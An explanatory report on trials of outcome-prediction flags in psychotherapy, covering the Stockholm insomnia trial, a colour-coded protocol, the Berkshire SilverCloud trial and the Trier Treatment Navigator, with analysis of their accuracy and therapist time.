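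The remaining patient had stopped logging on and felt unsupported by her therapist. After the therapist listened to her difficulties, she considered the possible adaptations and decided to continue with the original programme, so acting on a flag does not always mean changing the plan.

Therapists could change the format of the treatment, the amount and type of contact, and how much they directed the patient. They could also rearrange the chapters or offer appointments in person. They could not add material on another problem, such as anxiety or a troubled relationship, even if the patient asked. The researchers set no limit on the time per patient, as long as the work fitted into normal hours and other patients did not lose out. Supervisors checked that the amount of support was reasonable.

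The trial therefore tested more help with the same treatment, and provides no evidence about switching treatments or referring patients for medication. Forsell thinks the best response for some patients might be to treat a second disorder or help them deal with social services, but the trial's rules excluded both. The researchers recorded what therapists did for each patient, but the thesis leaves analysis of those records to later work, so it is unclear which adaptations helped.

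### What happened to the three groups

On the trial's 28-point insomnia scale, a drop of at least 8 points counted as a response and a final score below 8 as remission. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient achieved neither.

| | Unflagged | Flagged, adapted treatment | Flagged, unchanged treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score before treatment | 16.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |
| Average score at classification | 11.7 | 16.6 | 15.5 |
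| Average score after treatment | 7.5 | 10.7 | 12.4 |
| Failure | 34 of 149 (23%) | 18 of 49 (37%) | 32 of 50 (64%) |
| Response | 98 of 149 (66%) | 29 of 51 (57%) | 18 of 51 (35%) |
| Remission | 81 of 149 (54%) | 13 of 51 (25%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |

The failure figures leave out three flagged patients who had no final score. The other percentages count those three as not having improved.

Extra support reduced the failure rate from 64% to 37%. The researchers report this as an odds ratio of 0.33. The odds of failure are the number of patients who failed divided by the number who did not, so they were 18 to 31 with extra support and 32 to 18 without it. Support cut the odds of failure to about a third, but the risk of failure with support was still a little over half the risk without it. Remission rates did not differ statistically significantly between the flagged groups.

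The benefit looks more modest in the average scores. Patients with extra support improved by an average of 8.3 points over the whole course, compared with 5.9 for those without it. These averages fall on either side of the 8-point threshold for a response, so a moderate difference in improvement was enough to turn many failures into successes.

The supported patients still did somewhat worse than the unflagged ones. Treatment failed for 37% of the supported patients and 23% of the unflagged patients, and the unflagged patients were about twice as likely to reach remission. The difference in failure rates was not significant, so the researchers conclude that the two groups were equally likely to fail. But it only just missed significance, with an odds ratio of 0.51 and a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the counts, of 0.25 to 1.02.

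After classification, flagged patients whose treatment was unchanged improved at a rate statistically similar to that of unflagged patients. Most of the flagged patients had fallen behind in the first three weeks, and those who got no extra help stayed behind.

Some of the benefit might come from how patients answered. They did not know about the flags or the draw, but a patient who starts getting regular telephone calls may rate their sleep more generously. No group received the same attention without the problem-solving, so the trial cannot show how much the interview itself contributed.

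Therapists knew which patients in the unchanged group had been flagged and might have given up on them, which would have exaggerated the benefit of the extra support. Supervisors watched for this, and therapists spent as much time per completed chapter on these patients as on unflagged ones. The trial may also have understated the benefit, because six patients in the unchanged group started another treatment for their sleep, compared with two in the adapted group.

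### Therapist hours for each failure prevented

Extra support lowered the failure rate by 27.3 percentage points, so therapists had to adapt treatment for about four flagged patients to prevent one failure. This estimate is imprecise because the comparison included only 99 patients. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 to 46 points, which corresponds to between two and twelve patients for each failure prevented.

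Therapists spent an average of 180 minutes on each patient in adapted treatment and 111 on each patient in standard treatment. The extra 69 minutes, which include the interview, come to about 14 minutes in each of the remaining five weeks. On these figures, preventing one failure took a little over four hours of extra therapist time.

This figure is probably too low, because the 111 minutes is an average for everyone in standard treatment, flagged or not. Flagged patients in the unchanged group received 24 minutes less than unflagged patients, because they completed fewer chapters and gave their therapists less to reply to. Their average works out at about 93 minutes. Patients in the adapted group received about 87 minutes more than that, which raises the therapist time needed to prevent one failure to a little over five hours. This still excludes the time therapists spent posting materials,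 making calls that nobody answered, attending supervision and producing the classification.

Forsell estimates what would have happened if all 102 flagged patients had received extra support. The share of successful treatments among the 251 patients would have risen from 61% to 72%, with 28 fewer failures. The extra support would have taken about 148 hours of therapist time, or 87 minutes per flagged patient. Seventy patients would still have failed, including 34 who would have received no extra support because the algorithm had not flagged them.

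If 36% of the 102 flags were wrong, as in the unchanged group, about 37 would have been false alarms. If these patients took as much time as the others, roughly an hour and a half each, they would have accounted for about 53 of those 148 hours. They might have taken less, because there may be little to sort out with a patient who is recovering anyway.

The extra support showed no sign of doing harm. In the adapted group, 24% of patients reported some negative effect of treatment, compared with 31% in the unchanged group, and nobody reported a serious one. Forsell can hardly imagine a downside to giving extra help to a wrongly flagged patient, especially as the patient has a say in what the help will be. This argument would not apply if a flag led a clinic to end someone's treatment.

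### Judging a flag after acting on it

In the adapted group, 31 of 49 patients did well, but we can't tell from any one patient's record whether the extra support was the reason. Because patients were assigned at random, we can estimate that about 18 of the 49 would have done well without the support and that the other 13 did well because of it.

If the clinic had given extra support to every flagged patient, with the same results as in the adapted group, 63% of them would have done well. The clinic might then have concluded that 63% of its flags were false alarms, when the true figure was about 36%. The classifier's balanced accuracy would have appeared to be 57%, not far above chance, instead of 67%. It would have looked worse only because the therapists had prevented many of the failures it predicted. More effective support would make the flags look even less accurate, and if every flagged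 patient did well as a result, every flag would look like a false alarm.

A manager who saw those figures might switch off a useful system. A developer who updated the software with the same records could do less obvious harm. The records would show that patients who start slowly usually recover, so the software might stop flagging patients like those who had recovered only because they were flagged.

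A service that acts on all its flags can still count its missed cases, since unflagged patients continue in standard treatment. It could count false alarms by testing the software on records from before the flags were introduced, or by leaving a random sample of flagged patients in unchanged treatment. The second option is harder to defend now that a trial has shown a benefit from extra support.

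Older records have some of this problem too, because therapists also respond to what they notice. In another of Forsell's studies, 14 therapists at the clinic predicted the outcomes of 897 patients with depression, social anxiety or panic disorder, and never correctly predicted a deterioration. Forsell suggests that the clinic may have referred some patients elsewhere when therapists saw them getting worse, which would have kept those correct predictions out of the data.

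### How accurate a flag has to be

The trial's success shows that a balanced accuracy of 67%, which Forsell and colleagues proposed as a minimum in 2022, was sufficient for this treatment. The trial tested only one classifier, so a less accurate one might also have worked. According to Forsell's thesis, a fully automatic version that used only the patients' own answers would have reached 62% and spared therapists from rating each patient.

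The thesis also uses a 1983 study by Eisenberg and Hershey as a benchmark. Clinicians in that study wanted to be about 65% to 70% sure that a treatment was appropriate before prescribing it. Forsell compares this with balanced accuracy, but the clinicians were judging a probability for a single patient. The corresponding figure in the insomnia trial is the positive predictive value, which was 64%. The clinicians were also considering medical treatments that can seriously harm patients who do not need them, so they had good reason to be more cautious than a therapist deciding whether to make a telephone call.

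Another method, which Pauker and Kassirer developed in the 1970s, derives the threshold from the consequences of acting:

T = 1 / (B/C + 1)

In the usual reading, B is the benefit of helping a patient who would otherwise fail, C is the downside of helping one who would not, and T is the probability of failure above which helping is worthwhile. If B is four times C, the threshold is 1/(4 + 1), or 20%, so a flag that is right 64% of the time is easily good enough. Forsell thinks psychotherapy research is still far from putting real numbers into the formula, because so little is known about the harms of treating or not treating.

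The unflagged patients, as a group, would also exceed a 20% threshold, since 23% of them failed. Forsell and colleagues accept that treating everyone as at risk would probably improve results overall, but they reject the idea because there are too few therapists. In that case, the practical limit on flags is the number of patients a service has enough therapists to support.

### Support without a flag, and flags before treatment

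No unflagged patient in the trial received extra support, so the trial cannot show how much the clinic gained by using flags to choose who got it. If extra support prevented the same number of failures per hundred patients among flagged and unflagged patients, choosing patients at random would have worked as well. A more plausible guess is that it would prevent the same proportion of each group's failures. Therapists would then have to support about ten unflagged patients to prevent one failure, compared with about four flagged patients, so using the flags would save a good deal of time.

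The result also may not apply fully to other patients, because the researchers excluded people with depression and only a fifth of the participants had any other psychiatric disorder. Only three patients in the trial deteriorated, so it provides little evidence on how to respond to a flag for deterioration. The researchers measured outcomes only up to the end of treatment, and some of the benefit may have faded afterwards.

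Insomnia may be an unusually easy case, because therapists know which parts of the treatment matter and can focus on getting patients to do them. Forsell suspects that in depression or anxiety the extra contact could more easily drift away from the main treatment. Simple models based on weekly scores reached 67% balanced accuracy for depression and 70% for social anxiety by week 4, and the same group has since developed a machine-learning tool. However, even an accurate flag helps only if the therapist can respond to it effectively.

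*Effects of a Triage Checklist to optimize insomnia treatment outcomes* (2025) reports a more recent trial, which followed 245 insomnia patients aged 50 or over for a year. Before treatment began, researchers used a checklist to predict which patients would do better if they started CBT with a therapist instead of a digital programme. The checklist picked out 137. The researchers then randomly assigned all 245 patients to one of two strategies. One offered only the digital programme. The other followed the checklist's recommendation at the start and moved patients from the digital programme to a therapist after two months if they had not responded.

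The strategy that used the checklist led to greater reductions in insomnia and the use of prescription sleeping pills, but the effects were small. The choice of strategy explained about 1% of the variation in insomnia scores among all patients, and 2.3% among flagged patients. The checklist had some predictive value, since flagged patients improved less than the others when both had only the digital programme. But none of the unflagged patients started with a therapist, so this trial also cannot show whether they would have benefited just as much.

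## Written rules for each level of risk in online therapy

Unflagged patients in the Stockholm insomnia trial continued with standard treatment. In its next trial, the same research group also gave therapists instructions for unflagged patients. *Study protocol for a triple-blind randomised controlled trial* describes how 401 adults with depression, panic disorder or social anxiety took a 12-week online CBT course. About half of the therapists had a machine-learning tool that gave each patient one of four colours, and a manual with instructions for each colour. For two colours, the manual set how many minutes to spend on the patient each week.

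### How the tool chooses a colour

The model is a random forest trained on the records of more than 6,000 earlier patients of the Internet Psychiatry Clinic. It averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a different random sample of those records. Its inputs include weekly symptom scores, age, sex and a rating in week 2 of how credible the patient finds the treatment. Many other inputs describe what the patient does on the website, such as how often they log in, how much they write in messages and homework reports, and how long they take to fill in a questionnaire. The symptom scores influence the predictions most.

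Every night, the software predicts each patient's symptom score at the end of treatment. A patient is green if the predicted score falls in the range of earlier patients who succeeded, meaning their symptoms halved or ended below the clinical cut-off. The researchers divided the earlier patients who failed into a milder half and a more severe half. A patient is light red if the predicted score falls in the milder half's range and dark red if it falls in the more severe half's range. The protocol describes light red patients as "likely to fail" and dark red ones as "very likely to fail", but the colour depends on how severe the predicted symptoms are, not on a calculated probability of failure.

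Yellow means the prediction is too uncertain to act on. Every patient is yellow for the first two weeks and stays yellow after that if the range of likely final scores crosses a boundary between colours. In the clinic's old records, this rule left an estimated 88% of patients yellow at week three and none at week seven. Most patients would therefore get their first definite colour between weeks four and seven, with five to eight weeks of treatment left. The researchers expect the tool to help less when the flag comes late.

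According to the protocol, the model had a balanced accuracy of around 74% on earlier patients. It is a random forest from the comparison by Hentati Isacsson and colleagues, in which a simple regression performed about as well as more complex models. It was chosen partly because it gave usable ranges around its predictions, which the yellow rule requires.

Besides the colour, the therapist sees a graph of the weekly scores with the predicted final score, a comparison of the patient's activity with that of earlier patients at the same stage, and a history of the predictions. A therapist can use these to check whether a red colour follows one bad week or a steady trend, but the instructions depend only on the colour.

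### What therapists had to do

| Colour | Prediction | Instructions for the therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Success | Spend about 10 minutes a week. Write shorter replies, encourage independent work and keep to the main diagnosis. |
| Yellow | Too uncertain | Continue as usual, at about 15 minutes a week. |
| Light red | Failure | Send a questionnaire about possible problems, then suggest limited changes by message. |
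| Dark red | Failure with more severe symptoms | Phone the patient as soon as possible, suggest an adapted plan and check it with the supervisor. |

These rules limit the burden of a false alarm when the prediction is less serious. A light red patient who is actually doing well may only have to answer a questionnaire. If the answers show no obvious problem, the therapist can wait, provided the supervisor agrees. If the patient is still light red one or two weeks later, the therapist must make at least one change. Waiting lets the therapist check the earlier prediction against later ones, but it uses up a week or two of treatment time.

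The rules do not allow the therapist to wait when a patient is flagged dark red. The telephone interview resembles the one in the insomnia trial and covers technical difficulties, time, homework, motivation, contact with the therapist, events outside treatment and whether the patient understands the reasoning behind the exercises. If the therapist has trouble arranging a call, the supervisor helps to find an alternative, such as the questionnaire used for light red patients. The resulting changes to treatment can take more of the therapist's time than those for a light red patient.

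Therapists with and without the tool still received the platform's ordinary notices when a patient had been inactive for a week or gave answers that suggested a risk of suicide.

### Overriding a colour

Therapists could override both the colour and the manual. The protocol gives the example of a dark red patient who is active and motivated, does the exercises correctly and shows no need for extra support. After consulting the supervisor, the therapist could let this patient continue as planned but had to document the decision and keep monitoring them.

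The protocol is inconsistent about what must follow a dark red colour. Its rule requires an assessment and some adaptation whatever the therapist thinks, but its example lets the therapist leave the treatment unchanged. A later passage on ethics leaves the final decision to therapists, except that they must carry out the dark red telephone assessment even if they consider it unnecessary. The example and the ethics passage are compatible if the call is compulsory and the changes after it are optional. The trial's registry entry, Karolinska Institute's *Evaluating Clinical Routines for ICBT*, is stricter and requires adjustments after a dark red colour. A clinic that copied these rules would have to choose which version to follow.

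A compulsory call with optional changes seems better. Therapists in the insomnia trial often discovered the problem only during the call, so a therapist who cancels it because the patient seems fine may never find out why the patient was flagged.

The protocol's example of a justified override is not entirely convincing. The model already uses the patient's logins, messages and homework reports, so a therapist who overrides a flag because the patient is very active is reusing much of the same information. Whether the patient does the exercises correctly is new information, but somebody who does everything correctly and still isn't improving may need a different treatment, and the flag could be the first sign of that.

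The therapist has to give the supervisor a reason before doing less than the manual requires. The written record lets the clinic compare overrides with later outcomes, and would also matter if anyone questioned who was responsible for the decision.

### Thirteen missed cases in a hundred patients

The researchers calibrated the tool to rate about as many patients green as red, because about half of the clinic's patients fail. Suppose that 50 of 100 patients would fail under usual care, and that the tool's sensitivity and specificity are both 74%. (The protocol gives only the balanced accuracy, so the real figures may differ.) If we ignore yellow ratings, the tool would flag 37 of the 50 patients who would fail and miss 13. It would also flag 13 of the 50 who would succeed, so 74% of its flags would be correct.

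Therapists would spend some time on questionnaires and calls for the 13 false alarms. The 13 missed cases are more worrying, because therapists are supposed to cut support from about 15 minutes a week to 10 for these patients, who needed more. Missed cases are the main risk of the study, according to the protocol.

With 50 green patients in treatment at once, reducing their support would save therapists 250 minutes a week, but 65 of those minutes would come from patients who were going to fail. Extra support in the insomnia trial took about 14 minutes a week for each flagged patient, so 50 red patients would need 700 minutes a week. The savings would cover only about a third of that, or more if the changes for light red patients stayed small. A clinic that could find another four hours of therapist time a week for every 100 patients could keep the green patients' support unchanged.

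The average also combines three treatments with very different failure rates. In Forsell's thesis, treatment failed for 77% of earlier patients with social anxiety, 51% with depression and 24% with panic disorder. The table shows what the same sensitivity and specificity would mean at three failure rates.

| Per 100 patients | Would fail | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed cases | Green patients who would fail |
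|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three treatments together | 50 | 37 | 13 | 13 | 26% |
| Social anxiety | 77 | 57 | 6 | 20 | 54% |
| Panic disorder | 24 | 18 | 20 | 6 | 10% |

On these assumptions, therapists would be cutting support for green patients with social anxiety even though more than half of them would go on to fail. The real figures are probably better, because predicted scores will tend to lie closer to failure where most patients fail, so the tool should flag a larger share of the patients who need support. But a clinic would have to count the errors separately for each treatment before it could safely reduce anyone's support.

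There are two safeguards for missed cases. The software updates the colours every night, so a green patient whose scores get worse can turn red later. Therapists can also decide that a green patient needs more time, and the researchers reminded them that the tool cannot assess every situation correctly.

### Can therapists spot the missed cases?

The second safeguard works only if therapists notice that a patient will do badly when the software predicts success. *Accuracy of Therapists' Predictions of Outcome in Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavior Therapy*, by Forsell, Mattsson and colleagues, examines how well online therapists foresee bad outcomes. An earlier version of the study, in Forsell's thesis, is the one in which Stockholm therapists never correctly predicted a deterioration.

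In the fourth week of treatment, the therapists predicted whether each patient would finish with symptoms like those of a person without the disorder, whether the patient would improve or deteriorate, and by how many points. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 53% to 73%, depending on the disorder and the outcome, compared with 66% to 81% for statistical models that used only symptom scores. The therapists' predictions of the point change explained 13% to 18% of the variation in outcome, while a simple regression explained 34% to 43%.

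Therapists were also too optimistic. They predicted good outcomes about twice as often as those outcomes occurred, except for remission from social anxiety. Their confidence varied widely but was unrelated to whether they were right.

The comparison with the statistical models is indirect because the models' figures come from a different group of the clinic's patients. The study does add to Hannan and colleagues' earlier experiment, in which the therapists could not see the questionnaire scores. The Stockholm therapists probably could, since the clinic's platform shows them the weekly scores as a graph. If so, seeing the scores was not enough to correct their optimism.

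An optimistic therapist is more likely to dispute a red colour than a green one. The rules guard against this by requiring a supervisor's agreement before a therapist does less than the rules prescribe for a red patient. They have no similar check on reducing support for a green patient, although optimism would do the most harm there. An inexpensive check would be to send every patient the questionnaire used for light red patients halfway through treatment.

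### What patients and therapists knew

Patients were not told their colours. Therapists presented the questionnaire and the telephone interview as a routine check-up, and the interview guide leaves out the tool, the colours and the patient's symptom scores.

The researchers had two reasons for this. They did not want to influence patients' answers to the weekly questionnaires, which measured the trial's main outcome. They also wanted a therapist to assess each prediction, in case it was wrong, instead of passing it straight to the patient. A patient told that treatment will probably fail might well become discouraged, and on the figures above, about a quarter of such warnings would be wrong.

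But Barkham and colleagues would like patients to confirm or dispute a flag, which they cannot do if they do not know about it. Calling the check-up "routine" is also slightly misleading, since the manual required one only after a red colour. And if a therapist proposes a new plan, the patient would presumably want to know that the old one seemed likely to fail.

Secrecy is harder to justify for green patients, who get shorter replies without knowing why, than for red patients, who are offered help and can decline it. The researchers did not involve patients in designing the trial, because therapists were the tool's main users, but they recommend seeking patients' views in future work. Outside a trial, a therapist could tell the patient that progress has been slower than usual at this stage and ask what is getting in the way. That would give the patient an honest reason for the call without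 presenting an uncertain prediction as a fact.

Neither patients nor therapists knew the trial's full purpose. The researchers randomly assigned both to treatment with or without the tool, and told them only that the study compared two slightly different ways of organising treatment and supervision. They then told the therapists without the tool that they were testing a more intensive form of supervision, so both groups of therapists had reason to think they were in the experimental group. The therapists signed an agreement not to discuss the details with outsiders or with therapists in other supervision groups. The assessors did not know who was in which group, which makes the trial triple-blind, but the supervisors did know because they worked with both groups.

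To make the cover story more believable, the researchers recruited final-year psychology students and psychologists in their first year of supervised practice. These therapists had little or no experience of online therapy and were less likely to recognise usual care. But adapting a treatment takes more skill than standard online support, so experienced therapists might make better use of the flags.

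Therapists without the tool could still see each patient's weekly scores and had instructions to monitor them. The trial therefore compares the combination of predictions and written rules with ordinary monitoring. If the combination helps, the trial will not show how much of the benefit came from the predictions and how much from the phone calls the rules required.

### Results still to come

The last patient finished treatment in July 2024, and the researchers planned to start their analysis in February 2025. In early 2026, the registry entry still listed the study as active and showed no results, and none appear to have been published elsewhere. People outside the research group therefore can't yet tell whether the rules helped red patients or harmed green ones.

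The trial should be able to answer both questions. The software's colours did not affect treatment in the group without the tool, so the researchers can count false alarms and missed cases there. In the other group, a correct flag can look like a false alarm if the patient gets help and improves. The researchers also plan to compare unflagged patients in the two groups for signs of harm. Therapists and supervisors watched for individual patients who were getting worse quickly, but the trial had no data monitoring committee or interim analysis, so the researchers would find a smaller harm spread over many green patients only at the end.

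If the trial finds no clear benefit for red patients, it may have been too small to detect one. The researchers planned its size for an effect of 0.50 standard deviations, partly because the insomnia trial had found 0.59. They accept that 0.50 may be too high, since De Jong and colleagues later found 0.36 for feedback with support tools. If about 200 patients turned red and a fifth of them gave no final score, a simple comparison would detect an effect of 0.36 only about six times in ten. The planned analysis uses all the weekly scores and may do somewhat better.

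Any patient who turns red, even briefly, will count as flagged if the software's log shows that the therapist saw the colour. The main analysis will therefore include some patients who turned red only in the last two weeks, when there was little time to change anything. The researchers plan a separate analysis without them.

### Predictions without set responses in Berkshire

In a completed trial in England, online therapists also saw machine-learning predictions, but apparently had no set response to each one. *Incorporating a deep-learning client outcome prediction tool as feedback* (Hisler, Young and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, run with a National Health Service (NHS) talking-therapy service in Berkshire. The service's clients had mild to moderate depression or anxiety and used SilverCloud, a commercial platform for online CBT. Every 10 to 14 days a practitioner, typically a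 psychology graduate trained in brief CBT-based support, reviewed each client's progress and usually sent a message of about 150 words.

The tool used a model that Prasad, Chien and colleagues (2023) developed from the records of 45,876 SilverCloud clients and described in *Deep learning for the prediction of clinical outcomes in internet-delivered CBT*. It is a recurrent neural network, which processes a series of measurements in order and updates its prediction with each new one. The version that therapists used needed only the answers to two questionnaires, the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety. It predicted whether a client would reliably improve, which in the trial meant a fall of at least 6 points on the PHQ-9 or at least 4 on the GAD-7.

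Hisler and colleagues report that the model was 83.9% accurate, while Prasad and colleagues report more than 87% accuracy after three or more reviews. By comparison, a tool that predicted "no improvement" for everyone would have been right for about 74% of clients on the PHQ-9 and 62% on the GAD-7, because only about 26% and 38% of clients in the original data improved reliably on those measures. Prasad and colleagues also used a client's last available score as the outcome when the client left early. For those clients, the model had to predict only a short way ahead, which may have been easier than predicting the outcome of a full course.

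In the trial, the tool gave each prediction as one of five phrases, from "very unlikely to improve" to "very likely to improve". Therapists attended a training session on the tool's accuracy and what the predictions meant, and practised with example cases. As in Stockholm, they were told not to share the predictions with clients. The service did not ask clients for explicit consent because the study counted as service development and the researchers received only anonymous data.

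According to the registry entry, *A deep learning probability model to deliver feedback-informed, internet-delivered psychotherapy* (2021), therapists would use the predictions with all their clients. But the tool produced predictions only for clients who started with a high enough score and completed at least three questionnaires. The 55 participating therapists treated about 2,400 clients, but the analysis covers only 1,034 clients of 51 therapists. Many of the other clients had dropped out in the first two or three weeks, when a flag might have been especially useful.

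### What changed for clients

Hisler and colleagues randomly assigned 26 of these 51 therapists to use the tool and 25 to work as usual. Over eight weeks, depression and anxiety fell at the same rate in both groups. The trial was large enough to detect an effect size of about 0.16, so it probably did not miss a substantial benefit for clients in general.

Clients whose therapists had the tool were slightly more active on the platform. On average they visited 11 more pages, completed 14 more activities and used 0.5 more of the platform's tools, although they did not log in significantly more often or spend significantly more time there. If the flags had caused the extra activity, flagged clients should have shown the largest increase. But flagged clients visited only three more pages when their therapist had the tool, while unflagged clients visited 25 more.

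The researchers found one clinical benefit, among flagged clients, whose first prediction on either questionnaire was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to improve. These clients were an estimated 5% more likely to improve reliably on the PHQ-9 if their therapist had the tool. The researchers found no such benefit on the GAD-7 or in average PHQ-9 scores, and they recommend replication. They tested flagged and unflagged clients separately on nine outcomes, so one or two significant differences could have arisen by chance.

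The statistical test was also less direct than that summary suggests. It tested whether the gap between flagged and unflagged clients was different when therapists had the tool, and the gap was smaller. But by the paper's estimates, about half of the narrowing came from unflagged clients, who reached reliable improvement slightly more slowly with the tool. That slowdown was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence of harm, but that is no reason to credit all of the narrowing to better care for flagged clients.

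The small effect has several possible explanations. Hisler and colleagues suggest that a short written message gives a therapist little opportunity to act on a prediction, compared with a telephone call. The tool also flagged 63% of clients, so it did little to help therapists decide whom to concentrate on. Finally, the paper describes no required response to a flag, such as the Stockholm telephone interview, and no manual of possible changes. A small effect without such support would fit De Jong and colleagues' finding of larger effects in studies with support tools, but a single trial without set responses cannot show that rules would have increased the effect.

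All eight researchers worked for SilverCloud or its parent company during the study, so they had an interest in a favourable result. But they reported plainly that there was no overall benefit.

### What the therapists thought

After 12 weeks, the therapists with the tool rated statements about it, with a score of about 3 being neutral. They found the predictions clear (4.3) and useful (3.7), wanted to keep the tool (3.9), and agreed that it was reassuring (4.0) and confirmed their own assessments (3.8). Confirming their assessments is not necessarily a good sign, because therapists tend to be optimistic and a flag is most valuable when the therapist had not expected it.

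Therapists agreed that if a client was predicted not to improve, they would look more closely at the client's profile (3.9) and spend more time working out what was preventing improvement (3.8). They disagreed that nothing could then change the outcome (2.2). About half reported spending more time on difficult cases, and 41% discussed cases more with a supervisor or mentor.

The therapists were much less willing to do what the green rule in Stockholm required. When the tool predicted improvement, they tended to disagree that they would reduce their support (2.7) and agreed that they would keep it the same (4.2). Hisler and colleagues point out that therapists may be reluctant to admit to spending less effort on anyone, and that the service allowed the same time for every review. These answers are self-reported, and the published results do not include a check of what the therapists wrote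 to flagged clients.

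## Whether therapists follow the advice of the Trier Treatment Navigator

Therapists in the Berkshire trial saw a prediction for each client but apparently had no set response to it. Therapists at Trier University's outpatient clinic, in western Germany, get much more advice. The Trier Treatment Navigator recommends a strategy before therapy starts, flags patients who fall behind, and offers exercises and videos for whatever seems to be holding a patient back. *Precision Mental Health and Data-Informed Decision Support in Psychological Therapy* (Lutz, Schaffrath and colleagues, 2023) reports that therapists may apply or overrule this advice, so the system has no equivalent of the compulsory telephone call in Stockholm. Whether it helps or harms patients therefore depends on how good the advice is and whether therapists follow it.

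### Advice before therapy starts

The system is based on the records of 1,234 former patients of the clinic. It uses a new patient's intake questionnaires to estimate their risk of dropping out, and shows that risk beside the clinic's average. The estimate depends on factors such as symptom severity, personality traits, education and what the patient expects of treatment.

The system also recommends a strategy for the first ten sessions. In the interview *A glimpse in the future of psychotherapy*, Wolfgang Lutz says the choice is between starting with problem-solving techniques and first building motivation and focusing on the therapeutic relationship. A third option mixes the two.

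*Working Towards the Development and Implementation of Precision Mental Healthcare* (Lutz, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) explains how the software chooses which strategy to recommend. It finds up to 30 former patients who most resemble the new one and looks up which strategy their therapists reported using. It then calculates the average improvement by session 10 under each of the three strategies, as an effect size. If one strategy did better than both others by at least 0.1, the software recommends it.

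A margin of 0.1 is very small for so few patients. Even with 30 patients under each strategy, chance would typically shift the difference between the two averages by about a quarter of a standard deviation, so some recommendations may reflect mostly chance. Also, the former patients' therapists chose their own strategies. If they used problem-solving mainly with patients who were ready for it, those patients may have done well because they were ready.

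Models that recommend one whole therapy over another have a similar weakness. Lutz and colleagues' 2023 article reviews four of them. For each, researchers compared patients who happened to receive the recommended therapy with patients who received a different one. The table gives the advantage of the recommended therapy as an effect size.

| Choice of therapy | Patients used for the test | All patients | Strongest recommendations |
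|---|---|---|---|
| Two trauma therapies for post-traumatic stress disorder | The 317 used to build the model | 0.40 | – |
| Three exposure-based programmes for post-traumatic stress disorder | The 149 used to build the model | 0.47 | – |
| CBT or psychodynamic therapy, mixed diagnoses | 413 others from the same dataset | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| CBT or person-centred therapy for depression | 255 others from routine care | 0.21 | 0.38 |

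When researchers tested a model on new patients, the two average advantages were much smaller, and neither was statistically significant. The advantage was significant only for patients with the strongest recommendations. A therapist who disagrees with a weak recommendation therefore has little reason to follow it. A strong recommendation deserves more thought, although these comparisons were between whole therapies, not strategies for the first ten sessions.

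The system can also show therapists which colleagues have treated similar patients. *Randomized controlled trial to evaluate the effects of personalized prediction* (Lutz, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2017), the protocol for the system's main trial, describes a graph of the ten most similar former cases and who treated each one. A therapist who doubts a recommendation can ask those colleagues what worked, and may learn things that the effect sizes don't show.

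### The patient flagged at session 9

Before every session, patients answer 11 questions about anxiety and depression on a touch screen. *Why do patients go off track?* (Schilling, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) describes how the software decides whether to flag a score. The software estimates the expected treatment response using only similar former patients who improved. The failure boundary is the upper limit of a 90% confidence interval around that expected response, and the software recalculates it at every session from the sixth to the thirtieth.

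A flag at Trier therefore means that a patient is doing worse than similar patients who got better. It does not directly show how many patients with such scores went on to do badly. One slightly better week usually won't remove the flag, because the patient's score must fall below the boundary and also be lower than the score that first crossed it by more than measurement error.

The therapist gets an email when a patient goes off track. The online system then shows a symbol for each of five problem areas: suicidality and other risks, motivation and goals, the therapeutic alliance, social support and life events, and emotion regulation. Three of these come from Lambert's checklist, and the Trier group added risk and emotion regulation. If the patient's answers cross the cut-off in an area, its symbol turns orange and the therapist can open the material for it. Otherwise the symbol stays green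 and the material stays locked.

For the patient flagged at session 9, the symbols for motivation and goals and for the alliance showed a problem. Clicking on either one opens a page that summarises the topic and lists the patient's answers, with the worrying ones in red. The page then gives questions for the therapist to think about, such as which of the patient's concerns need consideration, followed by suggested interventions with worksheets and video examples. Therapists can also practise by responding, as they would in a session, to videos of actors playing patients in difficult situations.

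When those two symbols appear together, the goals of the therapy would be a sensible place to start. The alliance questionnaire covers agreement on goals as well as the emotional bond, so a patient who never really accepted the goals could seem both unmotivated and at odds with the therapist. An exercise to increase motivation might then make things worse if it pushed the patient towards a goal the therapist had chosen.

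Barkham and colleagues end the example when the two problem areas give the therapy a new focus. The example illustrates the procedure but provides no evidence that it works.

At Trier, all patients fill in the checklist every fifth session, rather than after a flag as in Lambert's system, so the answers behind the symbols can be up to four sessions old when a flag appears. If the patient lost a job last week, the symbol for life events may still be green. The therapist should therefore ask about recent events whatever the symbols show.

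### Which problems go with being not on track

Because of the regular schedule, patients who are on track fill in the same questionnaires, so researchers can check whether flagged patients really have more problems than other patients. Schilling and colleagues did this with 413 patients from the trial while it was still running. Of these, 140 (34%) were not on track at some point. The table shows how many patients had crossed the cut-off in each area at session 6.

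| Problem area | Stayed on track (273) | Went off track (140) |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidality and other risks | 27% | 39% |
| Emotion regulation | 35% | 45% |
| Social support | 9% | 18% |
| Life events | 5% | 14% |
| Therapeutic alliance | 3% | 6% |
| Motivation | 4% | 5% |
| At least one area | 53% | 74% |

The differences for risk, social support and life events were statistically significant, and the other three areas did not differ clearly. Most of the patients in the right-hand column had not yet gone off track at session 6, which means many of their problems came before the flag.

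The patient in the published example was unusual, because few patients crossed the cut-off for either motivation or the alliance. Emotion regulation was the most common problem in both groups. When a patient is flagged, the alliance symbol will often be green, so many flags will not lead to a talk about the relationship.

An orange symbol is also weak evidence about the cause of a flag. It shows a therapist where to look, but more than half of the patients who stayed on track had crossed at least one cut-off. Their therapists saw no orange symbols because the software shows these only for flagged patients. Of the 249 patients with at least one problem area, 42% went off track, compared with 22% of the 164 patients without one.

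Schilling and colleagues also used data from 6,544 sessions to test whether the scores in each area predicted that a patient was not on track. Suicidality and risk, low motivation, and stressful life events predicted this when the researchers analyzed the areas together. Social support predicted it only when analyzed alone, and the alliance and emotion regulation did not predict it. The result for suicidality is partly circular, because one of the 11 questions that determine whether a patient gets a flag is about suicidal thoughts.

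Motivation predicted going off track even though hardly any patients crossed its cut-off. The researchers' explanation is that a drop in motivation can set back flagged patients' progress, even though these patients are not less motivated in general. A patient whose motivation fell from high to middling would still have a green symbol, and the therapist could not open the material on motivation. Comparing the latest answers with earlier ones would reveal the drop.

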